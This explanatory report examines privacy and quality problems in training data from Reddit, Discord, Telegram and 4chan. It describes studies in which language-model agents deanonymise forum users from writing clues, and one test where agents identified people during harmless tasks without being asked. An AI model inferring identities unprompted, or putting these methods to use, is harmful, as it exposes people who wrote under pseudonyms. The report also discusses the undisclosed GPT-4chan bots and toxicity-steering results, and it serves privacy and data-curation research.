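In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) took 520 Reddit profiles from Pushshift, containing 5,814 comments. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could work out about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Then they gave nine language models the comments, without the subreddit names, and compared the models' guesses with their own.

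GPT-4's answers matched the researchers' on 85.5% of the details, the highest rate among the nine models. The rate was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. Many clues were incidental. In one of the paper's illustrations, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model identifies the city.

The researchers also ran the comments through commercial software that removes names, places, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4 could still infer location about 55% of the time. The software worked best on details people had stated outright, where GPT-4's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points. Accuracy fell by less than 8 points on the details that human readers had found hardest.

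These scores measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also have been wrong. Staab and colleagues chose subreddits where people were likely to discuss personal matters, so a random Reddit user would probably reveal less. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and the experiment shows what was already possible in 2023.

Knowing that someone is a woman of about 40 in Melbourne doesn't identify her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could connect an account to a person. To check the answers, they found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an agent that could search the web.

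The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but it would have taken hours, and few people would pay for that much work to identify a stranger who had annoyed them online.

Lermen and colleagues then tested larger groups without web searches. Software summarised what each account revealed, looked for similar profiles and compared the most promising ones. The researchers measured how many people the software could match while keeping nearly all its guesses correct, because an attacker gains little from a long list of wrong names.

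| Task | Accounts to choose from | Matched with 99% of guesses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Match someone's posts in a general film subreddit to their posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Match someone's older Reddit comments to their newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third |

An older method, adapted from research that identified people by their film ratings, matched almost nobody in these tests. The software scored low in the film subreddits, where it had only opinions about films to work with, but it found people much more easily when they had discussed more of the same films in both profiles. With 90% of its guesses correct, it matched 3.1% of people who had discussed one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

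All these figures may exaggerate the danger to someone trying to stay hidden. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding, and two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. For ethical reasons, they didn't try to unmask any really anonymous Hacker News or Reddit users, and they withheld their code and data.

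The team did test the agent on one set of real, partly redacted texts: interviews that Anthropic had published about how scientists use AI. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent identified nine, as far as the team could verify, and got two wrong.

Other researchers have found similar abilities with different data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the Netflix film ratings from which researchers had identified users years earlier. With very few ratings per person, the agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In another test, agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked to.

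In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined whether stronger masking would help. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on the subreddit r/IAmA, then asked language models to identify the person behind each. The five best setups succeeded on 47% to 48%. They then masked the names of people, places, organisations and the like in a sample of the interviews that models had identified. At least one model still identified 85.3% of them.

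The sample included only people whom the models could identify in the first place, so the 85% failure rate for masking doesn't apply to people in general. The subjects also had public web pages for the models to find. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, many of them with people who aren't scientists, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They had no answer key, so they may have missed some.

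Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better than masking and halved the models' average accuracy. But some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcript errors, and a training set full of invented jobs and cities would be less useful for studying people.

### Names removed, text intact

None of these experiments used Discord messages. Much of Discord is short banter about games, which reveals less than a scientist's account of her research, and a teenager is less likely than a scientist to have a professional page that an agent could find. The share of people whom a stranger could identify from *Discord Unveiled* may therefore be small, but even 1% would be more than 47,000 people.

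The collection also makes identification easier. Staab and colleagues worked with about eleven comments per person. *Discord Unveiled* averages roughly 350 human-written messages per user, though the heaviest posters must account for a large part of them. Someone might mention her school in 2019, a sports injury in 2021 and a university course in 2023, and the shared code would connect all three. Members who don't have public profiles today may create them later, and the files will still be available for comparison.

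The masking offers some protection against a curious reader who opens a file to find out who wrote a message. It offers much less against someone who spends a few dollars on using a language model to identify authors, and almost none against a former friend from the same server who remembers the conversation.

Training a chatbot does not require most of the risky details. A model can learn how people take turns in a conversation if the speakers are labelled A and B, with new labels assigned in each conversation. Anyone preparing Discord text only for chatbot training could also remove server names and posting times, and mask phone numbers. The text would still contain clues about the speakers, but it would be hard to assemble ten years of them about one person. Researchers studying communities over time need to link each person's messages, so for them it makes more sense to restrict who can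 get the text, as with the Telegram archive TeraGram.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that before releasing a dataset, researchers test whether AI agents can identify people in it, since they can't undo a release. Their paper appeared a year after *Discord Unveiled*, so the Brazilian team couldn't have known the later results. But Staab and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that models could infer where people lived from comments with the place names removed, and the Brazilian team didn't remove place names from the Discord messages.

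## Telegram archives and their unreliable sources

Training on Telegram posts is better documented than training on Discord conversations. At least one open Persian training set includes Telegram posts as a named part.

### Everyday Persian in a training set

In *naab* (2022), Sabouri, Rahmati and colleagues released about 15 billion words of Persian text for training language models. Most of it came from web crawls, and the largest part is formal prose. Because Telegram is popular in Iran, they also chose Persian channels about sport, daily news, jokes, films and entertainment, and copied their posts. This added about 100 million words, or 0.7% of the total. The researchers call this part small but rich because it contains the Persian that people currently use in daily life.

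Persian speakers write differently in a chat than in a newspaper. "I want" is *mikhaham* in formal prose and usually *mikham* in a message to a friend. A model trained mainly on news and encyclopedia articles will have had far more examples of the formal version. The Telegram paragraphs in naab average 15 words, against 573 in its largest source, so they also give a model examples of brief writing.

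The cleaning software kept only Persian letters, some Arabic letters and basic punctuation, then dropped very short lines. This removed links and usernames in Latin script, which unintentionally protected some privacy, but names in Persian letters remained. It also removed emojis, which carry much of the tone in a chat. Sabouri and colleagues describe choosing channels by topic and don't mention asking the people who ran them for permission.

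The Ukrainian collection UberText 2.0 has a section of posts from public Telegram channels, and UzCrawl contains Uzbek text from both websites and Telegram blogs. In countries where Telegram has largely replaced blogs and forums, a crawl of ordinary websites probably misses a lot of informal writing.

*TeleScope* (2025), another Telegram archive, includes channels in Tagalog, Swahili, Somali, Punjabi and other languages for which developers have little training data. The TeleScope paper recommends the archive for building language technology. But TeleScope leaves out the text of the messages, according to a comparison of Telegram archives in the TeraGram paper. A developer could use it to find Somali channels but would then have to collect the posts separately.

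Fine-tuning takes much less text. For *Towards Better Understanding of Cybercrime* (2024), researchers downloaded 5,455 messages from the public channel of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacking group. Eight language models translated some of them, a human translator picked the best versions, and the team used 100 messages to train and check a specialised translation model. The researchers probably had no practical way to ask the hackers for permission.

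### Following the forwards

TeraGram is the largest of these archives, with 5.95 billion messages from about 712,000 chats (Golovin, Mohr and colleagues, 2026). Only about 10,000 of the chats are groups. Almost all the others are channels, so the archive contains much more broadcasting than conversation.

Telegram offers researchers no official access to its data, so the team used snowball sampling. The crawler starts with a few known channels, called seeds, and downloads everything they have posted. When a channel forwards a post, Telegram normally shows where it came from, and the crawler adds that source to its queue. It then downloads the source and follows its forwards in the same way.

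Golovin's team ran the crawler from May to November 2025 through 200 accounts to get around Telegram's per-account limit. The crawler had to vote in open polls to see their results, so the team subtracted its votes afterwards.

From the chats waiting to be downloaded, the crawler always picked the one it had found forwarded most often. Suppose 20 of 100 English-language channels cover politics and the other 80 cover cooking, football and other hobbies. If the political channels constantly forward one another's posts while the cooking channels mostly post their own recipes, the crawler will tend to download the political channels first, and politics could make up more than 20% of the sample.

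The crawler starts with one political channel and finds 100 forwarded posts in it. Ninety come from 15 other political channels, six from each, and ten come from ten hobby channels, one from each. Of the 25 channels it has now discovered, 60% are political, compared with 20% of all channels. If it has time to download only 15, it takes the ones forwarded most often, all of which are political. Their posts probably contain more political forwards, which push the hobby channels further down the queue.

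TeraGram's crawler discovered 4.54 million chats and downloaded about 16% of them, so the order of its queue strongly affected which chats it collected. The crawler ordered the queue by counting forwarded messages and ignored subscriber numbers. A channel that posts 200 times a day therefore has more chances to move up than one that posts a careful weekly essay, even if more people read the essay.

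Researchers can partly correct for this by giving heavily forwarded channels less weight, but weighting can't add data that was never collected. The missing data includes private groups and any public channel or chat that no chain of forwards connects to a seed.

The team had a decent reason to favour popular chats, because leaving out most small public groups protects people who may not expect a large audience when they write there. The rule also suits research on how news spreads, since the most forwarded channels are the ones that spread it. But it selects the wrong channels for a sample of how people ordinarily write.

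### A hundred political channels

The seeds were the 100 largest channels in the politics category of a ranking website on 15 May 2025. By a count of the published list, 82 are in English. Many support Donald Trump or promote QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. Their names include TrumpChannel, WhiteHatsQ and Qanon_storm_incoming.

Golovin and colleagues recorded the topic that most distinguished each seed channel from the others. The topic was allegations of election fraud for six channels and "luciferian satanism" for two.

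The team chose these channels by size, so they may fairly represent the largest English-language political channels on Telegram. But they are a narrow starting point for a crawl of English-language Telegram as a whole, which also has channels about films, phones and cryptocurrency. Where the crawler could compare the chat a message was forwarded from with the chat it was forwarded to, both were in the same language 83.3% of the time. The crawler therefore probably reached most English chats through other English chats, and ultimately through these seeds.

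In the rest of the archive, Russian accounts for 56% of the chats whose language the team could identify, Farsi for 15%, Arabic for 12% and English for only 6%. Nine of the seeds were in Russian and none were in Farsi or Arabic, so the crawler evidently reached chats very different from those it started with.

### Copies, notices and adverts

Only 53.7% of TeraGram's messages are unique. The team kept the duplicates, which it attributes to greetings, one-word replies, bare links, and adverts that channels post repeatedly.

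Most developers remove exact copies from their training sets, which makes the duplication less serious than it sounds. Removing them would shrink the Telegram archive a lot, but it would leave one copy of every advert and any version that differed by a word.

The archives also contain many of the notices that Telegram puts in place of removed posts. In the English-language chats, the phrase "due to copyright" appears about 36.6 million times, roughly 21 times as often as "one of the", and almost always in a single sentence telling readers that Telegram can't display a message. Training a model on these chats without deduplicating them would teach it to reproduce that sentence.

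Other repeated passages come from the channels themselves. A line listing the social networks Gettr, Truth Social, Rumble and Telegram, probably a footer that channels attach to their posts, appears about 302,000 times. Another footer, which begins "help us spread truth!", appears about 182,000 times. Deduplicating whole messages wouldn't remove these footers, because the text above them changes each time. A developer would need a filter that detects repeated passages inside documents, as the third pass in Olmo 3 does.

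Registered bots wrote 0.14% of the messages, compared with nearly 18% in the Discord collection. The low figure may leave out other automated messages, because administrators can use software to run a whole channel. Golovin and colleagues leave counting those channels to later research.

### Where the links lead

The team estimated how much unreliable news the archive contains by looking at the websites people linked to. It used ratings from Hause Lin and colleagues (2023), who combined several sets of expert judgements into one score from 0 to 1 for each news site. Researchers commonly treat sites that score below 0.6 as unreliable.

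Golovin's team collected the links from English-language chats and removed those to social networks, search engines, shops and similar sites. It then drew a random 1% of the rest, about 861,000 links. About 60% of these led to sites scoring below 0.6.

For comparison, the team ran the same analysis on every tweet from 21 September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Links in those tweets mostly led to sites scoring between 0.6 and 1. The researchers also cite Edoardo Di Martino and colleagues (2025), who classed only about 15% of sources on mainstream English-language social media as questionable.

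The gap is too large to dismiss, but it is a poor measure of the difference between Telegram and Twitter. The Twitter sample includes everyone who tweeted that day, while the Telegram sample covers ten years of posts from channels that a crawler found by following forwards from political seed channels. A fairer test would start from the 100 largest political accounts on Twitter and follow retweets, which might well produce a less reliable set of links.

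The score also applies to the whole website rather than the individual article, so a football result on an unreliable site counts as unreliable. A link to a false story counts the same whether the person posting it believes the story or is mocking it. Because the team sampled links, a channel that posts 300 links a day influences the result as much as 300 channels that post one each.

The rating mainly covers American media, so Golovin and colleagues didn't apply it to Russian or Farsi chats. English chats are only 6% of the archive. The result shows that these English chats contain many links to sites that experts distrust, which matters to a developer choosing English text. It doesn't show that most news on Telegram is unreliable.

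The team also used software to group a million messages in each of four languages by topic, and a language model to name the groups. The English topics include "antisemitic narratives", "climate change hoax" and "jfk assassination conspiracy". The Russian topics include cats, book giveaways and winter weather, and the Farsi topics include love poetry and the price of poultry.

These labels are easy to misread. The software puts messages that fit no particular topic into a leftover group. In English, this is the largest group, with 64% of the messages, and it is called "political conspiracy". The other three languages have equally large leftover groups, and the Russian one is called "political economy russia". Among the real English topics, football is the largest, with 1.1% of the messages, while antisemitic narratives account for about 0.2%. The 64% therefore doesn't measure how common conspiracy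 theories are, though they are common enough to form several topics of their own.

### Archives with other starting points

In *TGDataset*, La Morgia, Mei and Mongardini (2025) tried to avoid starting from a narrow set of seed channels. They took the ten most popular channels in each of 18 categories, including humour, films, sport, religion, medicine and politics, so only ten of the 180 seeds were political. They then followed forwarded messages from those seeds until July 2022.

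The crawl started from varied seeds but still found many channels promoting conspiracy theories, and others trading in stolen card details or spreading Nazi propaganda. This suggests that such channels are a normal part of Telegram and don't turn up only when a crawl starts from political seeds. La Morgia and colleagues published one list of channels promoting Sabmyk, then a new conspiracy theory, and another of channels promoting other conspiracy theories. But a list of channels doesn't show what share of the text they wrote, and a crawl that favours forwarding will favour people eager to spread a message.

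Other archives are narrower by design. Pushshift, the project behind the big Reddit archive, built its Telegram collection by starting from channels about right-wing extremism and cryptocurrency. The German Schwurbelarchiv, whose name comes from a slang word for talking nonsense, concentrates on conspiracy theories. Its makers used AI to transcribe voice messages and videos, so it also contains words that people spoke rather than typed.

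The table uses figures from Golovin and colleagues and from La Morgia and colleagues.

| Archive | Chats | Messages | Starting point or focus | Message text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushshift Telegram | 27,800 | 317 million | Right-wing extremism and cryptocurrency | Included |
| TGDataset | 121,000 | 498 million | Popular channels in 18 categories | Included |
| Schwurbelarchiv | 6,000 | 40 million | German conspiracy theories | Included |
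| TeleScope | 71,000 | 120 million | General | Left out |
| TeraGram | 712,000 | 5.95 billion | The 100 largest political channels | On request |

Pushshift's Telegram collection has the most worrying seeds, but it may also be the most attractive archive to someone who wants dialogue. TGDataset contains only channels. In Pushshift's collection, channels posted about 192 million of the 317 million messages, so the other 125 million or so must come from groups, where people answer one another.

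The unreliable sources in these archives don't hinder the research they were intended for. A historian of German conspiracy theories, for example, needs a collection full of such theories. The same sources become a problem when a developer looking for informal German downloads the files because they are free and large.

### Platform, language or sampling

At least three things could explain why the English part of TeraGram looks odd. Telegram moderates lightly, which attracts people banned from other platforms. English speakers have many other places to talk, so the ones who choose Telegram may be unusual. And the crawler started from channels about Trump and QAnon.

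Light moderation can't be the whole explanation, because Russian and Farsi speakers use the same app and fill much of it with everyday subjects. Golovin and colleagues contrast Russia and Iran, where ordinary people get the news and the weather forecast on Telegram, with Western countries, where it mainly serves particular communities. This difference in use is probably the largest part of the explanation.

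The archive can't confirm it, though, because the English chats come from an unusual group of users and are also the closest to the seeds. The crawler could reach Farsi chats only through chats in another language, and by then it may have been many forwards away from American politics. A second crawl that started from the largest English channels about sport, films and technology would help separate the two explanations. If it found similar topics and links, the seeds would matter much less than they now appear to.

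The mix of languages seems to depend less on the seeds. TeraGram had mostly English seeds, but English makes up 6% of its chats, compared with 16% of the channels in TGDataset. The crawls took place years apart, which may explain some of the difference. Russian was the most common language in both, which probably reflects who uses Telegram.

Following forwards affects which messages are collected in every language. Even the Russian part of TeraGram consists of what channels forwarded, and news and outrage spread further this way than personal messages about things like holiday plans.

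Everyday topics don't make a source reliable, either. A Russian channel can post both weather forecasts and false reports from the war in Ukraine, and Golovin and colleagues had no rating that would identify such a channel. Telegram text is most useful to developers working in languages where nobody has measured its reliability well. Developers working in English can measure it, but they have plenty of other informal text to choose from. Sabouri's method of picking channels by hand avoids favoring heavily forwarded ones, but the selection depends on the taste and knowledge of whoever makes it. Researchers have tested how such text affects a model more directly with posts from 4chan.

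### Telegram's ban on AI use

Telegram's *Terms of Service for Content Licensing* now ban scraping, collecting or using data from the platform to train, fine-tune, test or deploy AI models. Telegram's separate rules for developers repeat the ban for anyone using its API, which was used to collect the messages in TeraGram and TGDataset.

The ban has one exception. Telegram may allow AI use if "all relevant users individually provide explicit, informed, affirmative and continued consent". The consent covers only the chat or channel where someone asked for it.

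Suppose nordlys74 belongs to a Telegram group of 200 heat pump owners, and a developer wants to train a repair chatbot on its messages. If everyone who wrote the messages has to agree, one refusal is enough to stop the project, or at least to remove that person's messages. An administrator can't agree for the group. Consent must be ongoing, so nordlys74 could presumably agree in March and change her mind in June, but the terms don't specify what should happen to a model the developer trained in May.

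Telegram's terms, as written, come much closer to asking writers for permission than Reddit's or Discord's do. Reddit sells access under a licence that its users can't revoke, and Discord reserves for itself the power to approve AI training.

The rule is easier to satisfy for a channel than for a group, because a channel may have only one or two writers. A team like Sabouri's could write to the administrators on its list and use only the channels whose administrators agree. It would also have to remove forwarded posts, since that agreement doesn't cover posts from other channels. An archive of 712,000 chats is too large for its collectors to ask everyone.

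The ban makes no exception for research. A university group building software to detect false news would need the same consent as a company building a chatbot, because the terms cover benchmarking and validation as well as training. This seems too strict, because people who run a channel full of deliberate lies are unlikely to give that consent.

Enforcement is also limited. If an app breaks the developer rules, Telegram notifies the account responsible, allows ten days to fix the problem, and then cuts off the app's access to the API. This might stop a crawler that is still running, but it doesn't affect an archive that people have already downloaded. Cutting off one app also doesn't stop others from reading the messages. Duong (2026), in *Telegram prohibits collecting data for AI use*, points out that Telegram's group chats are not end-to-end encrypted and that people who run bots can read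 conversations to provide their services. Other people can't easily see what a bot's owner does with those conversations afterwards.

### An open licence on top of a ban

Anyone can download TeraGram's metadata, which includes times, view counts, reactions, links, hashtags and the questions and answers in polls. The text of the messages is available only to "qualified researchers upon reasonable request". The crawler replaced names with codes before storing them, but Golovin and colleagues judged it infeasible to do the same for names inside billions of messages, so they did not release the text publicly.

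The team acknowledges that people who share an opinion in public aren't necessarily willing to have it analysed or put in a dataset. In the checklist attached to their paper, they call individual consent infeasible at this scale, which is true, but they chose the scale themselves.

The makers released the dataset under the Open Data Commons Attribution licence, which lets people share, change and use it for any purpose if they credit the source. But Telegram's terms forbid using the same data to develop AI. The licence covers only the rights of the people who compiled the database, so it can't give away the copyright of those who wrote the posts or release anyone from a contract with Telegram.

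Someone who downloads the open files and trains a model on them would therefore obey the licence, but they may be breaking Telegram's terms if they have an account. The ban may not bind someone who has never used Telegram, as with second-hand copies of the Discord messages.

The dates make it even harder to say who broke which rule. According to Duong's note, Telegram added the ban to its main terms in February 2026 and made a similar change to its terms for developers. TeraGram's crawler had finished running more than two months earlier. TGDataset stopped collecting in 2022, and its makers put the full text online for anyone to use. Telegram may have published the separate AI terms before February, so it is unclear which rules applied while TeraGram's crawler was running.

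Golovin and colleagues mention that Vincent Brockers, David Ehrlich and Viola Priesemann used the data in 2025 to fine-tune language models for research on how opinions shift in discussion. Priesemann also helped create TeraGram. Under the current terms, a similar new project would need permission from everyone whose posts it used.

Holding back the text is a sensible compromise, and much more careful than publishing it all, as the Discord collection's creators did. But it means the team decides who gets access. Golovin and colleagues list machine learning among the fields that could use the dataset, and their paper doesn't explain whether a company that wanted to train a chatbot would count as a qualified researcher.

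### The agreement with xAI

Telegram's terms restrict what other people do with messages, but Telegram could still change those terms or make its own deal. It appeared to have made one in May 2025, when its founder, Pavel Durov, announced a one-year partnership with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to offer the chatbot Grok to Telegram's more than one billion users.

Singh and Babu report in *Telegram, Musk-owned xAI partner to distribute Grok to messaging app's users* that xAI was to pay Telegram $300 million in cash and shares, plus half the money from any subscriptions xAI sold through the app. Musk replied the same day that nobody had signed a deal. Durov answered that they had agreed in principle and only formalities remained.

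The sum is much larger than the $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays Reddit for access to what people have already written, but xAI was paying to reach customers. Durov said xAI would receive only what users deliberately shared with Grok. Singh and Babu noted that even this could be valuable for training, since X, the social network that xAI owned, already used public posts to train its models.

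"Deliberately shared" protects the chatbot's user better than it protects everyone else. If kvist forwards nordlys74's message about her back operation to Grok and asks for a polite reply, he has chosen to share it, but she hasn't. The same would happen whenever someone asked a chatbot to summarise a group conversation.

Grok was already on Telegram by then. RBC-Ukraine's *Is ChatGPT no longer needed?* (2025) reported in March that paying Telegram subscribers could chat with it through an official bot. Neither company appears to have followed the announcement with news of a signed contract or a cancellation. cy-frog's *Telegram Grok Bot* cites user complaints that the official bot began failing in September 2025 and later stopped replying. This is weak evidence because the writer runs a rival bot and has a reason to say the official one no longer works, but neither company seems to have publicly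 contradicted it.

In late 2025 Durov launched Cocoon, a network that runs AI tasks on other people's computers. He says it keeps the tasks completely confidential. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Durov announces the launch of Cocoon decentralized network for AI computing* (2025), some of Telegram's automatic translations already go through it. A model has to read a message to translate it, but the message doesn't enter a training set unless someone keeps a copy.

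## What models learn from 4chan and other low-quality communities

People post on 4chan anonymously and without accounts. Its "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, has very little moderation, and racism and antisemitic conspiracy theories are common. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) collected 134.5 million of the board's posts. Other researchers have since used that archive to study what models learn from the board.

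### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. He released the result, GPT-4chan, in June 2022. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, quotes him saying the model captured the board's "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever". In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, someone describes giving the public demo four harmless prompts. One reply contained only a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

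This is roughly what one would expect from a model that finishes its training on a single community's posts. But GPT-4chan unexpectedly scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because they believe a popular myth. Kilcher announced that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model", though Fortune (2022) reports he also admitted that the test's flaws might explain the result.

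GPT-4chan probably scored higher than GPT-J on the multiple-choice version of the test because its answers were more random. It scored 0.225, and random guessing scores 0.226. Suppose a question asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum, and one of the four answers is that it stays in the stomach for seven years. A model that has read this myth many times will tend to choose it, and will do worse than chance on questions like this. If further training weakens the model's memory of the myth, its choices become more random and its score rises towards 25%. The Gradient suggests that training GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised its score even more.

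GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. But TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if the answer is irrelevant, so a reply that ignores the question and insults the person asking could count as truthful.

Most of the protest was about what Kilcher did with the model. He used bots to write more than 30,000 posts on /pol/ in a few days without telling anyone they were bots. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where people downloaded it over 1,400 times. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, argued that no ethics board would let researchers expose teenagers to such posts without their knowledge. Kilcher asked critics to name a concrete harm that other free models couldn't cause, and described the project as a prank.

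Hugging Face's chief executive wrote that he would have discouraged the bots. The company initially kept the model available because researchers might learn from it, then restricted access and finally removed it, but by then there were copies elsewhere. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement condemning the deployment while accepting that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it.

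### Mixing 4chan into pretraining

Few developers would fine-tune a chatbot on 4chan alone, so it is more useful to know what happens when some of this text gets into pretraining and the developer later trains the model to behave. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a series of models from scratch with Olmo-1B, an open design with about a billion parameters. They trained every model on the same amount of clean text from C4, a filtered selection of Common Crawl pages. They then varied the share of /pol/ posts from none to 25% in steps of 5%, which raised the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points.

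The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. One set, Toxigen, has prompts about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. The other comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) and consists of unfinished sentences that GPT-2 tends to continue with toxic text. Perspective, a widely used rating tool, scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 100.

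The researchers also tried several ways to correct the models after pretraining. The simplest was to add an instruction to be respectful. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Another method, steering, shifts the model's internal numbers as it writes, away from a pattern associated with toxic text.

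| Correction | Toxigen, clean text only | Toxigen, with 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean text only | RealToxicityPrompts, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

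Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. With any of these corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same correction. The difference was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for DPO and steering.

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues measured this as cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The clean model's loss of 2.60 before steering means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Strong steering raised this to about 18 tokens for the clean model and 25 for the 4chan model, so the 2.6 in the table came with much worse prediction of ordinary text.

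Weak steering gave the 4chan model a better trade-off between toxicity and loss than strong steering gave the clean model. The weakly steered 4chan model scored 16.3 on Toxigen with a loss of 2.65, while the strongly steered clean model scored 19.8 with a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's advantage shrank as steering got stronger. Under medium steering, it had nearly the same toxicity and loss as the clean model under strong steering.

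### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues explain the result with a theory about how models store concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other, on a scale from 0 to 1. (In mathematical terms, this is the largest absolute cosine similarity.)

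If the directions for toxicity and casual speech have an overlap of 0.8, steering a model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from casual speech, and it may start writing stiff, formal prose. With an overlap of 0.4, it moves only 4 units away from casual speech.

The researchers first tested the idea on a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. With so few dimensions, some features must overlap, and the largest overlap can't be less than the square root of 8/44, or about 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of around 0.8.

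They then looked for a similar effect in the language models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. Olmo-1B has 384 of these heads. The probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. But the 4chan model also had more heads where the probes were especially accurate, and steering used only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

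One possible explanation is that a model that has seen plenty of abuse can distinguish it from other content, which makes the abuse easier to suppress without damaging the model's other abilities. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. 4chan text is informal and argumentative as well as hateful, and C4 contains little text of any of these kinds, so polite forum arguments might have provided some of the same benefit.

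The experiment's model and training data were also very small by current standards, at a billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, so the best share of 4chan text may be different for a larger model. With steering, toxicity fell until that share reached 10% and then rose again, and the researchers call 25% exaggerated and advise against it. Someone who downloads a model trained this way and doesn't apply the steering gets the more toxic version. The tests measured offensive language but not false claims, so a model could stay polite and still repeat the conspiracy theory that the Rothschilds control the weather.

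### Damage from junk posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found lasting harm from a much smaller amount of text. They further trained four finished chat models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on posts from Twitter, now X. They then repeated a short round of instruction training, so that any difference would not simply come from the models forgetting how to answer questions.

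They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while the comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini marked posts as junk if they had superficial topics, including conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, or a clickbait style. The table shows how Llama 3, the largest of the four models, scored after training entirely on comparison posts or entirely on junk.

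| Test | Popular and short: comparison | Popular and short: junk | Judged by content: comparison | Judged by content: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with reasoning | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long texts | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

The model's most common failure on the science questions was answering without reasoning first, which is unsurprising after training on very short posts. But length was only part of the explanation. In a separate test, training on popular posts instead of unpopular ones lowered the science score by 16.6 points, while training on short posts instead of long ones lowered it by 10. This is a concern for developers who use Reddit votes as a quality filter, although WebText and Dolma set the minimum Reddit score at only 3.

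To repair the damaged Llama model, the researchers trained it on up to 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The model still scored 17.3 percentage points below the original on the science questions.

Posts that GPT-4o-mini had judged to be junk did less harm, and the harm mostly disappeared when they were mixed with other text. With 80% junk and 20% comparison posts, the science score was 77.6, slightly above the score with no junk. This second definition of junk included conspiracy theories, while the first did not. The study is therefore much better evidence against training on a stream of short viral posts than against having some conspiracy theories in a large, varied training set.

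Even the comparison posts made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions than it was before any of this training, when its risk score was 61.4. Almost any further training can weaken a model's safety training. Xing and colleagues note that their results come from one platform and may not apply to others.

These results don't really contradict Li's. Li's team mixed 4chan posts into a varied training set from the beginning and corrected the model afterwards, while Xing's team took models that already behaved well and trained them almost entirely on tweets. A developer who updates a finished chatbot with fresh social media posts is closer to the second case and probably has more reason to worry.

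### Politically sorted Reddit posts

Text can skew a model without being abusive or badly written. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political subreddits, and three from left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news. They first used a classifier to remove hateful posts, so that any effect would come from ordinary political writing.

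They then tested the models with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. A higher social score means more conservative. The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift they highlight was in RoBERTa, whose social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning subreddits.

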